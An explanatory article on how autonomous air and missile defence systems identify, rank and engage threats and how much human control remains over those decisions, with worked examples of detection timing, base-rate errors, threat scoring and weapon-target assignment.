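# Human control over threat ranking and firing decisions in autonomous air and missile defence

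## What active defence systems do and what is disputed about human control

Active defence means destroying or disabling an incoming weapon or aircraft before it strikes, while shelters, armour and dispersal limit the damage once the weapon arrives. Active defences use physical force, called a kinetic response, which may be gunfire, a missile or, in recent years, a small interceptor drone. Many ships and batteries also carry jammers and decoys that divert missiles without hitting them, but the dispute over human control is mostly about the use of kinetic force.

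Machines have done part of the work of air defence since the Second World War. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identifies the Mark 56, built by Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, as the first automatic air defence system. The institute counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems in 2017, 63 of them with more than one type. Software in these systems identifies objects, ranks them as threats, assigns interceptors to them and in some modes fires, often within seconds.

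### The kinds of system

The active defence systems with the shortest range are the close-in guns that ships carry as a last line of defence. The American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper each protect one ship and the water around it. Goalkeeper fires 4,200 rounds a minute and has a range of about two kilometres, according to figures from open sources in Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021).

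On land, similar systems defend against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Centurion C-RAM is a land-based version of the Phalanx gun. Israel's Iron Dome fires missiles at rockets and can cover a city or a stretch of border. Long-range air defence systems, such as the American Patriot and the Russian S-400, engage aircraft and missiles over a much wider area. The S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, out to 250 kilometres.

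Active protection systems on armoured vehicles intercept anti-tank rockets and missiles. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) gives Israel's Trophy as an example. Counter-drone systems are the most varied group, combining radars and cameras with guns, missiles, jammers and interceptor drones. According to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry reported in June 2026 that operators of its newer interceptor drones select the target and give the order, after which the drone can guide itself to the incoming aircraft and engage it.

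What owners let a system shoot at depends partly on where it is deployed. The land-based Centurion engages only airborne projectiles, whereas the ship-based Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders.

### The defence chain

All these systems run through roughly the same sequence.

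1. Detect. A radar, or sometimes a camera or heat sensor, picks up something in the air.
2. Track. Software joins successive readings into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity.
3. Identify. The crew or the software judges what the object is and whose it is, from its path and speed, from flight plans and, on some systems, from a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.
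4. Rank. Threat evaluation scores the tracks by the danger they pose to whatever the system is defending.
5. Assign. Weapon assignment settles which gun or interceptor goes against which track, and when.
6. Engage. The system uses force against the selected target.
7. Assess. Sensors or observers check whether the intercept worked. If it failed and time remains, the sequence goes back to assignment.

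Authors divide the chain differently. Bode and Watts (2021) use three stages in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Grigoraș and Mușat, writing about drones in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, use four: detect, identify, decide and defeat. They include checking the result in the last stage.

A person or a program can do almost any of the steps, and the division varies widely between systems. Goalkeeper's maker says it performs the whole process automatically, including choosing the next target. According to Grigoraș and Mușat, counter-drone command systems still require operators to examine each radar track and activate each weapon by hand. In either case, an error at one step affects later ones, so a wrong identity at step three can lead to a high rank at step four and a well-aimed missile at step six.

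### How much time there is

The curve of the earth sets a limit on warning. A radar cannot see a low-flying missile until the missile rises over the horizon, and the distance at which that happens depends on the height of both:

horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in metres

The constant comes from geometry. Radio waves bend slightly towards the ground, so engineers treat the earth's radius as a third larger than it is, about 8,500 km. From a height of *h* metres, the horizon is then √(2 × 8,500,000 × *h*) metres away, or about 4.12 × √*h* kilometres.

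A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes 31. A taller mast helps only a little. Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres adds less than 8 km, or about 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile and eight against the faster one.

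These figures are upper limits, because they are based on the radar detecting the missile the instant it clears the horizon and do not subtract the time needed to form a track, identify the missile or fly an interceptor out to it. Watts and Bode list a reported response time for Goalkeeper of five to six seconds. In that time the faster missile covers about 5 km, more than twice the gun's range, so Goalkeeper has to start responding well before the missile comes within range.

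A saturation attack leaves an operator even less time for each decision, because it sends more objects, or sends them faster, than the defence can handle one at a time. If ten of the slower missiles cross the horizon together, an operator who approves each shot has about nine seconds per missile, or about three seconds if they are the faster missiles.

The claim that there is no time for a human is strong for a sea-skimming missile but weaker for a single slow drone. A propeller-driven drone at 50 metres per second would need around nine minutes to cross the same 28 km, if the radar detected it at once. With drones, the pressure comes more from their number and from terrain that hides their approach, and Grigoraș and Mușat base much of their case for automation on these two factors.

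### Automated, autonomous, in the loop, on the loop

The most common definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense has used nearly these words since 2012, and the International Committee of the Red Cross uses a close variant. A ship's gun in automatic mode meets this definition. In doctrine published in 2011 and 2017, the British Ministry of Defence used a much narrower definition, limited to systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A gun that sorts targets by speed and direction falls far short of that. Critics called the British threshold unachievable, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee asked the government to bring its definition into line with those of other countries.

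"Automated" is no easier to define. Bode and Watts call a function automated if it follows a fixed sequence of actions, and autonomous if it can choose among several programmed actions based on sensor input. Autonomy in this sense does not require much intelligence, and even a robot vacuum cleaner has it. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, in their own catalogue, one advocacy group describes the Goalkeeper gun as "fully autonomous", while a trade website describes it as "fully automatic".

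Some of this confusion is motivated. A government that wants to keep a weapon out of the debate has a reason to call it "highly automated", which suggests more human control than "autonomous" does. A witness told the Lords committee that arms makers emphasise autonomy in their marketing but play it down before the United Nations. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) found in March that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, though states meeting in Geneva reportedly settled the basic elements of one in September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* similarly complains that people in the United States routinely conflate separate categories.

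Another disagreement is over what counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should now include the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. This situation is hardly new in air defence, where an interceptor sits in its launcher until the command system gives it a track.

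With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system engages unless a supervising person stops it, and the time the supervisor has to do so is called the veto time. Authors use these labels differently, so an official assurance that a human is "in the loop" can mean several things. Suppose a program picks the target and a person has to press a button before the missile leaves. SIPRI would call that in the loop, because the system needs human input at some stage. Bode and Watts, in their five-level scale of control, classify the same arrangement as on the loop, because the person only reacts to a choice the program has made. Elsewhere in the same study, though, they treat approval of weapons release as the mark of an operator in the loop. Revised US targeting doctrine, as reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI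 In Setting Military Targets*, uses "in the loop" for systems in which "a human initiates actions".

Speed makes the labels for human control even less clear. Bode and Watts argue that when a system operates at machine speed, a required approval becomes, in practice, a veto with a time limit. The operator has time only to accept or reject the system's recommendation.

SIPRI deals with confusion about autonomy by asking which functions are autonomous instead of whether a whole system is. A battery may track and rank threats automatically but still need a person's approval to fire, and a commander may change that setting during a mission. This approach is useful in practice because anyone who claims that humans are in control has to name the step at which they exercise it.

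### Where the judgement goes

Suppose a ship's captain puts a close-in gun into automatic mode at dusk, and at three in the morning it destroys a missile that nobody aboard had noticed. Engineers wrote the rules the software uses to tell threats from birds, perhaps decades earlier. Staff officers set the zones in which the gun may fire, and the captain chose the mode and the hour. These are examples of prior authorisation, which means human decisions made before an attack that later determine what the system fires at. At the moment of firing, the only decision left was whether to stop the gun, and nobody could make it because nobody had noticed the missile.

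Whether this counts as human control can depend heavily on what "authorise" means. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever told the British Parliament, on behalf of the Ministry of Defence, that in British operations a human assesses every target and authorises every weapon release. He made an exception for acquiring targets with a few defensive systems, including Phalanx, but insisted that a human still authorises the release. Yet according to the ministry's 2017 doctrine, Phalanx in automatic mode could destroy incoming rockets within "very limited parameters". The two statements are easiest to reconcile if switching on automatic mode counts as authorising the release. On that reading, one human decision may cover a whole night's engagements, against objects that were not yet targets when the person made it.

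Amoroso and Tamburrini use the term "boxed autonomy" for this kind of control, in which people set the target type, period and area in advance and the weapon acts alone within those limits. They think it works when commanders know beforehand what they will face, but works badly when civilians may enter the area after activation, as with the Harpy, a munition that circles for hours in search of targets. A ship-mounted gun with its crew nearby is an easier case. But an airliner can stray into an air defence battery's zone much as a civilian can enter the Harpy's, and people setting the limits in advance cannot allow for this unless they foresee it.

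Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that the obvious remedy, keeping a supervisor with a veto, is enough. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which they say gets worse when the person can only overrule the machine.

### A long-accepted use, or the precedent that lowered the standard

Many people who worry about autonomous weapons worry little about active defence systems. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns on the issue, notes that Goalkeeper and Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes the older systems as mostly defensive, often fixed in place, close to their operators and limited to set types of target. In 2020 the same coalition, which wants a treaty, wrote that Iron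 Dome and Phalanx seem to function "within the bounds of meaningful human control", the disputed standard central to the debate. It reasoned that they work within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human override.

The technical literature calls such weapons SARMO, for "Sense and React to Military Objects". They repeat a small set of actions in a structured setting with few civilians nearby, while people watch them constantly and can shut them down. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the category to argue against banning all autonomy in targeting, since a ban would cover weapons that hardly anyone objects to. There is also a military argument that requiring a crew to approve every shot may let through an attack that a faster system would have stopped, killing people the system was there to protect.

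Bode and Watts see this acceptance as a problem, because they think air defence is where the standard for human control slipped. Gunners in the Second World War still tracked aircraft by hand, even with sights that corrected their aim. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles then cut the time to react, and designers automated one task after another until the operator had gone from active control to passive supervision. They argue that this change became normal through use, without debate about the principle, and that it now shapes what governments regard as an adequate human role before the treaty talks have defined one.

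The researchers' evidence is a catalogue of 28 systems and a close study of five incidents in which air defences shot down airliners or friendly military aircraft. The incidents can show how supervision breaks down but not how often, because the researchers chose cases that ended badly and did not compare them with successful interceptions. Their claim that a norm is spreading is even harder to test because, by their own account, policymakers understand the norm without stating it.

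The reassuring view is less convincing for long-range missile systems. All five incidents involved guided missiles fired from ships or land batteries that could reach aircraft many kilometres away, and none involved a close-in gun or a system against rockets and shells. The SARMO description fits a gun that fires at mortar rounds over a base much better than it fits a long-range battery. The battery's intended targets include crewed aircraft, and civilian air routes may cross the area it covers. Campaigners who accept Phalanx do not necessarily accept an S-400 in automatic mode, and a Patriot failure is weak evidence against automatic fire at incoming shells.

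## How an incoming object is identified and ranked as a threat

A long-range battery's radar may show enemy bombers, friendly fighters and airliners at the same time. The crew rely on identification and threat evaluation to tell them apart, and both combine measurement with judgement. The radar measures each object's position and speed, but people decide beforehand which positions and speeds are suspicious and how important it is to protect each asset on the ground.

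### How a track gets an identity

The most direct evidence of an aircraft's identity is its transponder's reply to a coded radio query, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a civil aircraft cannot give the military reply and a friendly military aircraft may have a broken transponder or an outdated code.

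Crews therefore also look at how the aircraft behaves. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) lists rules that a land battery might use. An aircraft attracts suspicion if it enters a prohibited zone without permission, leaves the safety lanes for friendly traffic, or flies at a forbidden speed or height. In a conventional war it may also count as hostile or unknown if it answers an IFF challenge incorrectly, carries no insignia or drops paratroopers. These rules are a form of prior authorisation, because a staff officer drew the lanes and set the limits before the aircraft took off.

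Sensors can also help identify an object by its signature. A ship can detect an aircraft's radar emissions, which often show what type of radar it carries and so narrow down what the aircraft is. The spinning blades of a jet engine also leave a pattern in the radar echo. According to Roux and van Vuuren, such techniques mostly work at short range or with radars that follow a few targets, and the radar has to stay on the target for a long time. That is difficult when many objects arrive at once.

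The best evidence on how people combine these clues comes from the US Navy, which began studying the problem after two failures in the late 1980s. The crew of USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a threat, and the crew of USS Stark failed to recognise a real one. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises studies of personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence roles, on ships with the Aegis combat system. The studies identified 18 cues, of which people typically used 6 to 13. The six most important were, in order, the aircraft's country of origin, its IFF response, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to a civil air route and radar emissions; speed was not among the six.

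Participants first guessed what the aircraft was, such as an airliner, and then checked whether its behaviour fitted, rather than adding up the cues one by one. The researchers found no sign that anyone abandoned the first guess when the data conflicted with it. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, participants supplied an explanation that made the data fit. An experienced operator is therefore not a fully independent check on a mistaken label, at least if they see the label first.

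Newer systems may use learned classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell one kind of object from another. Volkov, Brechka and colleagues (2026), in *Review and Simulation-Based Analysis of Artificial Intelligence for Detection and Response*, tested several at Ukraine's air force university in Kharkiv. A neural network for images correctly recognised 94.3% of drones and aircraft in standard weather but only 86.7% in fog or rain. Retraining on new samples brought the average back to 91.5%. The team trained the models on synthetic data and open collections of aerial photographs, and ran 18 simulated threat scenarios but did no combat testing. Photographs taken from above are also a poor match for the view of a camera that looks up from the ground. The drop in bad weather is probably a better guide to performance in real use than the headline accuracy.

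### Why half the hostile labels can be wrong

A classifier with high overall accuracy can still be wrong about many of the objects it labels hostile, because most of what flies is harmless. Suppose a radar network follows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and its classifier flags 99% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the harmless ones as hostile. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 hostile tracks and 9.9 of the 990 harmless ones. About half of its hostile labels are therefore wrong, even though it labels 99% of all tracks correctly.

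Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one line:

odds after the label = odds before × (hit rate / false alarm rate) = (10 / 990) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 1

Odds of one to one mean a 50% chance that a flagged track is hostile.

Volkov and colleagues report higher error rates than this for the classifiers in their simulations, with a false alarm rate of 5.6% for the better models. If that is the share of harmless objects labelled hostile, and if the models catch 93% of hostile ones, the same 1,000 tracks would produce about 9 correct hostile labels and 55 false ones, so only about one hostile label in seven would be right.

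In a large raid where 500 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, the same 99% classifier flags 495 of them and only 5 of the others, so 99% of its hostile labels are correct. The reliability of a hostile label therefore depends on how many attackers there are, which the crew may not know when the first label appears. Liebhaber and Feher's list of display improvements, drawn from earlier interviews with air defence officers, includes a request to show base rates, meaning how common an event normally is.

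A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Two independent tests with these error rates would both flag 9.8 of the 10 hostile tracks and only 0.1 of the 990 harmless ones. In practice, the tests tend to fail together. For example, an electrical fault can silence a harmless aircraft's transponder and also upset its navigation, making it look suspicious on both tests.

Engineers can also make the classifier more cautious. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless tracks but catches only 90% of hostile ones. In about 1,000 tracks, 10 of them hostile, it would correctly flag about 9 attackers, miss 1, and wrongly flag 1 harmless track. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs the lives of people in a misidentified aircraft against those of people an undetected missile would kill. Test data cannot settle this, so whoever chooses the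 setting makes a moral judgement on behalf of every crew that later uses the system.

### Time and distance to closest approach

Identity alone is not enough to rank tracks, because a hostile aircraft flying home may matter less than an unknown one flying towards a power station. Roux and van Vuuren's earlier review, *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (2007), divides the assessment into capability (whether an object could do harm) and intent (whether it is trying to). It describes capability as fairly straightforward to assess, but intent as often very subjective because the software has to infer a pilot's purpose from movements and radar emissions.

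The usual starting point is geometry. Let **r** be the object's position relative to the thing being defended, and **v** its velocity relative to it. If the object keeps its course and speed, its distance after *t* seconds is |**r** + **v***t*|. That distance is smallest when the derivative of its square is zero, which gives the time to closest approach:

t = −(r·v) / |v|²

The miss distance is then:

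d = |r + vt|

For example, a missile might be 20 km east and 1 km north of a ship, flying due west at 300 metres per second. Then **r** is (20,000, 1,000) metres and **v** is (−300, 0) metres per second. The product **r**·**v** is −6,000,000 and |**v**|² is 90,000, so the time to closest approach, *t*, is about 67 seconds, and the missile passes 1,000 metres from the ship. A negative *t* would mean that the missile had already passed its closest point and was moving away.

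These results depend on how accurate the track is. According to Roux and van Vuuren, a medium-range search radar typically measures an object's bearing to within 0.1 to 0.5 degrees and updates every two to four seconds. At 100 km, an error of half a degree shifts the object's apparent position sideways by about 870 metres. The missile in the example moves only 1,200 metres in four seconds, so two readings may give a badly wrong course. Tracking software has to combine many readings, which takes time the defender may not have. Simpler formulas do not avoid the problem. Dunthorne, Chen and Dunnett studied the same calculation for two aircraft approaching each other and found that shortcuts based on rates of change are accurate only when one aircraft flies almost straight at the other.

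The formula also fails when the object turns. Roux and van Vuuren suggest a pessimistic alternative, in which the software assumes the aircraft will turn towards the asset as sharply as it can and then fly there at full speed. This guards against a late turn, but it makes any fast aircraft nearby look dangerous, including one that is only passing. They also suggest estimating the time until the aircraft could release a weapon, since a bomber does not have to reach its target to destroy it.

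### Rules, fuzzy sets, probabilities and neural networks

Rule-based scoring is the easiest kind to inspect. The simplest rules give a yes or no answer. For example, software might flag an aircraft whose speed differs from its own recent average by more than a set amount, and leave the rest to the operator. Liebhaber and Feher describe a fuller method that imitates experienced crews. It starts with a baseline threat rating for the supposed type of aircraft, on a scale from 1 to 7, and adjusts it for each cue. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8.

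The researchers compared this program's ratings with those of 17 experienced people on a set of tracks from an earlier experiment. The correlation was 0.708 (*p* = 0.022), and the program stayed within the range of variation among the people. A standard test gives that *p* value for that correlation when there are about ten pairs of ratings, so the comparison was probably small. The "correct" answers were the experts' opinions, and nobody checked the ratings against what the aircraft went on to do. A program that matches those answers reproduces how crews rate aircraft, including their habit of holding on to a first guess.

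Fuzzy scoring avoids sharp thresholds. With a threshold of 20 km, an aircraft at 19.9 km would count as close and one at 20.1 km as far away. A fuzzy system can treat both as partly close and blend the results of several rules. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) describes an air defence model with rules numbered up to 1,215. The first rule makes the threat low for a distant, slow, high-flying reconnaissance aircraft, and the last makes it high for a close, fast, low-flying aircraft on a strike mission. The designers wrote the rules for the extreme cases, and the program interpolated the others.

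The same model has a setting called the conflict level, which runs from 0 for peacetime to 1 for full-scale war. Users set it based on their own assessment of the situation, and it affects how the program classifies an aircraft's intent. The same flight path can therefore count as reconnaissance at one setting and as a strike at another. This is reasonable because attackers are more common in wartime, but if the user misjudges how tense the situation is, the error affects every aircraft on the screen.

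Fuzzy methods still need somebody's opinion. In *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Sahni and Das (2026) combine fuzzy sets with two standard decision techniques, one that turns experts' comparisons of the options into weights and another that ranks each target by how close it comes to an ideal case. They describe the expert opinions as subjective, and they ran the method in simulation.

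Bayesian methods express threat as a probability. A Bayesian network links variables such as speed, type and intent, and if one reading is missing, the software calculates with the others. Johansson and Falkman (2008) chose this approach in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation* because it handles imperfect observations.

Roux and van Vuuren's most advanced model is also probabilistic. It estimates the chance that an aircraft will attack an asset, the chance that its weapon will hit, and the chance that a hit will put the asset out of use. If those are 60%, 50% and 80%, the chance of the asset being put out of use is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24%. The model repeats this calculation for every plausible combination of aircraft, weapon and attack technique.

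The probability model's answer of 24% looks more precise than it is. The paper suggests taking many of the inputs from expert opinion and intelligence reports, and notes that the weapon's manufacturer typically supplies the chance of a hit. It recommends simpler scores as the default when the defender knows little about the enemy's weapons and tactics, and would let the operator switch the model off.

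Neural networks learn a scoring formula from examples, so someone must first supply the correct scores for those examples. In *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, Taşdemir and Atan (2026) assembled 223 cases from the results of 56 earlier studies. Each case needed values for 26 criteria, or 5,798 values in all, but the studies supplied only 1,552, so Taşdemir and Atan estimated the other 73%. They held back a fifth of the data, about 45 cases, for testing. The network's scores for those cases had a correlation of 0.96 with the scores they treated as correct.

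This result is much weaker than it looks, because it shows only that the network can reproduce a formula. Many of the gaps in the data were filled with values from cases that had similar threat scores, so the inputs already contained information about the answers. The "correct" score was itself an average of the score published in the earlier study and a weighted sum of the same inputs. The weights reflected how often earlier researchers had used each criterion. Distance received the most weight because 49 studies had included it, which does not necessarily reflect how much it affects danger.

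Taşdemir and Atan also asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target by priority, and their rankings differed widely. To reduce what they regard as individual bias, Taşdemir and Atan used averages and medians. Some of the disagreement may have been reasonable, however, since people who defend different places have different things to lose. In a demonstration with five aircraft, the model gave a bomber the highest score and put an aircraft that specialises in attacking air defences last, partly because its weapons had a longer range. A battery commander could well argue that a longer range makes an aircraft more threatening, because it can strike earlier. Taşdemir and Atan acknowledge that they have not fully tested the model on noisy, incomplete data in real-time combat, but they suggest that its scores could be used to prioritise automatic engagements.

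Since there are no agreed answers to compare a method with, researchers can train or judge it by outcomes. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment*, trained a network in game scenarios using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms*, propose comparing methods by how well the defended assets survive. Survival is a better test than agreement with experts because it measures what defenders care about. But the simulation's designers still decide how attackers behave and which losses count most, and a good weapon assignment program could hide a poor ranking.

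None of these studies tested a method on recordings of real attacks, partly because of secrecy. Roux and van Vuuren note that developers usually keep the inner workings of such systems secret, so systems in service may be better tested than the open literature suggests. Outsiders cannot check this, and official claims about a system's accuracy deserve caution until its owners say who decided the correct answers it was scored against.

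### What each asset is worth

On land, a battery usually protects several places and rarely has enough weapons to protect everything. Before deployment, commanders therefore draw up a list of defended assets, such as an air base, a bridge and a power plant, and give each a priority. Roux and van Vuuren name three factors that affect the priority: how much the asset matters to the mission, how easily engineers could repair it and how vulnerable it is to attack. They do not list the number of people inside, though a commander could count it towards the asset's importance to the mission.

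A much simplified score shows how these priorities affect the ranking:

score = asset value / time to arrival

Suppose a missile is 67 seconds from one asset and a slow drone is 120 seconds from another.

| Object | Time to arrival | Score if the assets are valued equally | Score if the drone's target is valued three times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 67 s | 1 / 67 = 0.015 | 1 / 67 = 0.015 |
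| Drone | 120 s | 1 / 120 = 0.008 | 3 / 120 = 0.025 |

If the commander values both targets equally, the missile ranks first. If the commander values the drone's target three times as highly as the missile's, the drone ranks first, as it does at any ratio above about 1.8 (120 divided by 67). Both objects fly the same way in each case, and the ranking changes only because someone entered a different value, possibly weeks earlier.

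The ranking also changes as time passes. If the drone's target is given the higher value, the missile returns to first place after about 41 seconds, because its time is running out faster. By then it is 26 seconds from impact. A crew that worked strictly from the top of the list would have spent most of the available time on the drone. That may be the right choice if the drone's target is a hospital and the missile's is an empty hangar, but the operator who sees the list during the attack did not make that choice.

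The way the software combines scores is another choice. Roux and van Vuuren multiply an aircraft's threat to each asset by the asset's priority and add up the results:

T = V₁T₁ + V₂T₂ + … + VₙTₙ

Here the *V*s are the priorities, which sum to 1, and the *T*s are the threats to each asset. Suppose three assets have priorities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. One aircraft flies at the most important asset and has threat values of 0.9, 0 and 0, for a weighted total of 0.45. Another flies among all three and has a threat value of 0.5 for each, for a weighted total of 0.5, so it ranks higher. If the software used only the largest weighted threat, the first aircraft would rank higher, with 0.45 against 0.25. Either rule is defensible, but few operators are likely to know which one their system uses.

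A ship that defends only itself mostly avoids having to weigh the value of different assets, because it has only one to protect. Roux and van Vuuren observe that navies often run the defence systems on these ships fully automatically, with missiles as the main threat. When a ship protects others in a convoy, somebody has to decide how much each of them is worth.

### Iron Dome and rockets that will miss

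Israel's Iron Dome decides whether to intercept a rocket based on the value of what it would hit. An unguided rocket follows a fairly predictable path once its motor burns out, so radar readings from early in its flight are enough to estimate where it will land. The software compares that point with a map of protected areas. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the battery normally does not intercept it. In the simplified score above, such a rocket has an asset value of zero, so it ranks last however soon it will land.

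This selectivity saves interceptors for the rockets that would hit a town, since an interceptor costs far more than most of the rockets it destroys. It depends on predicting accurately where each rocket will land. Without air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees has a range of *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 1% error in the speed therefore changes the range by about 2%, or 200 metres for a 10 km flight. Planners need a margin around each protected area to allow for such errors. A wider margin protects more people from a wrong prediction but uses up interceptors on rockets that would have hit nothing.

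The map also reflects human judgement. An isolated farm or new camp missing from it counts as open ground, even if people are there. Requiring human approval for every shot would not necessarily catch the mistake, because the crew may see only the interceptions that the software proposes. In that case, they would not be asked about a rocket it had already filtered out, and people could be left undefended without anyone having considered the decision.

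Impact prediction is much less reliable for weapons that can steer. A drone crossing empty fields may turn towards a town a minute later, so a crew cannot safely dismiss it just because its present course leads to nothing that needs defending.

### The Royal Navy's trials of Startle and Sycoiea

In May 2021 the Royal Navy tested two programs for identifying and ranking threats during the Formidable Shield exercise off the coasts of Scotland and Norway. The trial took place aboard the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster, against a supersonic missile threat (UK government, *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*). The exercise involved more than 3,000 people and missiles ranging from sea-skimming weapons flying at twice the speed of sound to ballistic missiles (Royal Navy, *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles*, 2021).

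Startle, built by the British company Roke, monitored the air picture and gave operators real-time alerts and recommendations, according to Scott's report for the defence publisher Janes, *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of ‘ASD/FS-21’*. Sycoiea, from the technology company CGI, handled the next two steps, threat evaluation and weapon assignment. Scott describes both as decision aids, which leaves the choice with the crew. The government claimed that the software improved early detection and sped up engagements, but its announcement is weak evidence of how much time the crews gained or how often the recommendations were right.

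It is hard to trace what became of the two programmes. *Threat Detection Systems on Royal Navy Warships Upgraded* (ASDNews, January 2025) reports on RECODE, a project to improve the combat management system through which Royal Navy operators use their sensors and weapons. That system's functions include threat evaluation and weapon assignment, but this does not show that the Navy adopted Sycoiea. A UK government case study describes another programme, MEWP, whose open design should make it easier to try out new threat evaluation algorithms. It presents automation as a way to free operators to manage "on the loop" instead of struggling with data "in the loop". Officials thus present the move from approving to supervising as a benefit in itself, and promise that it will lead to faster and better-informed decisions.

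### What a ranked list does to the operator's attention

Even when an operator makes the decision to fire, the software can largely determine which tracks the operator considers. If the list contains 30 tracks and the operator spends five seconds on each, the operator will have looked at 12 after a minute, and the software's ranking will have determined which 12. The track that mattered may be among the other 18. The operator could have examined it, but nothing on the screen gave a reason to.

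The case for ranking is still strong. Liebhaber and Feher describe ships' operations rooms with more than 20 consoles and up to eight display styles, where crews copied critical data by hand onto a whiteboard or notepad. Their proposed priority list would show the most threatening tracks at a glance and draw on more data than existing systems did. Without such a list, operators would still have to look at some tracks before others, guided by habit and whatever caught their eye, and a mediocre ranking could easily be better than that.

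It matters a great deal whether the operator can see why a track is ranked at the top. Liebhaber and Feher recommend showing every cue that went into the score, with bars for how far each one raised or lowered it. They also prefer the words high, medium and low to numbers, because officers told them that a number suggests more precision than a threat rating has. Earlier studies they cite found that the order of information affected the judgements of Navy and Army air defence officers, so a sorted display may influence what people conclude as well as where they look. Liebhaber and Feher based their proposals on experiments and interviews, and say the finished display still needed a usability study. Even with a well-designed display, automation bias could undo some of the benefit.

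Roux and van Vuuren write that a threat evaluation product will sell only if it confirms what operators already think, because operators are often set in their ways and differ in their methods. They also want each operator to be able to choose which models contribute to the threat list. This keeps people in charge in an obvious sense, but if operators switch off models that produce rankings they disagree with, the list offers them little protection against their own mistakes.

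*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report from Australia's defence research agency, DST Group, suggests a more demanding arrangement in which operators would form their own ranking and consider the software's options alongside it, so that a disagreement would prompt a second look. The software was still a prototype without a finished display. Lack of time is the larger difficulty, because an operator with only seconds for each missile in a raid could hardly rank them all independently and then compare the two lists.

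## How interceptors are assigned and plans revised during an attack

Once the software has ranked the threats, the defender has to decide which interceptors to fire at each one. The simplest rule is to fire one interceptor at each threat, in ranked order, until the interceptors run out. This rule doesn't account for interceptors missing, or for one launcher having a much better shot at a given missile than another, as may happen. Operations researchers therefore look for the plan with the smallest expected loss, an optimisation problem they call weapon-target assignment and have studied since the 1950s.

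### The assignment formula

The standard problem is to choose the plan that makes this sum as small as possible:

expected loss = Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

- *j* numbers the threats and *i* numbers the interceptors.
- *V*ⱼ is the value at risk, meaning what the defender loses if threat *j* gets through. Threat scores from the previous step can feed into it.
- *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor *i* destroys threat *j*.
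- *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan sends interceptor *i* at threat *j*, and 0 if it does not. Each interceptor can go to only one threat.
- Πᵢ multiplies over all the interceptors, and Σⱼ adds up the results for all the threats.

Any number to the power 0 is 1, so an interceptor sent elsewhere doesn't affect the product. Each threat's term is then the value at risk times the chance that every interceptor sent at that threat misses. Norkin's *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) uses the same formula for groups of identical weapons, so *x* can be any whole number.

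Suppose two missiles are heading for assets worth 10 and 4. The battery has three identical interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying either missile. It can allocate all three in four ways.

| Sent at first missile | Sent at second missile | Expected loss, first asset | Expected loss, second asset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 4.00 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
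| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.36 | 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 | 0.11 | 10.11 |

The best plan fires two interceptors at the first missile and one at the second. Each extra interceptor fired at the same missile adds less than the one before, because it matters only if the others miss. At the first missile, the first interceptor cuts the expected loss by 7, the second by 2.1 and the third by only 0.63, while a single interceptor at the second missile cuts it by 2.8.

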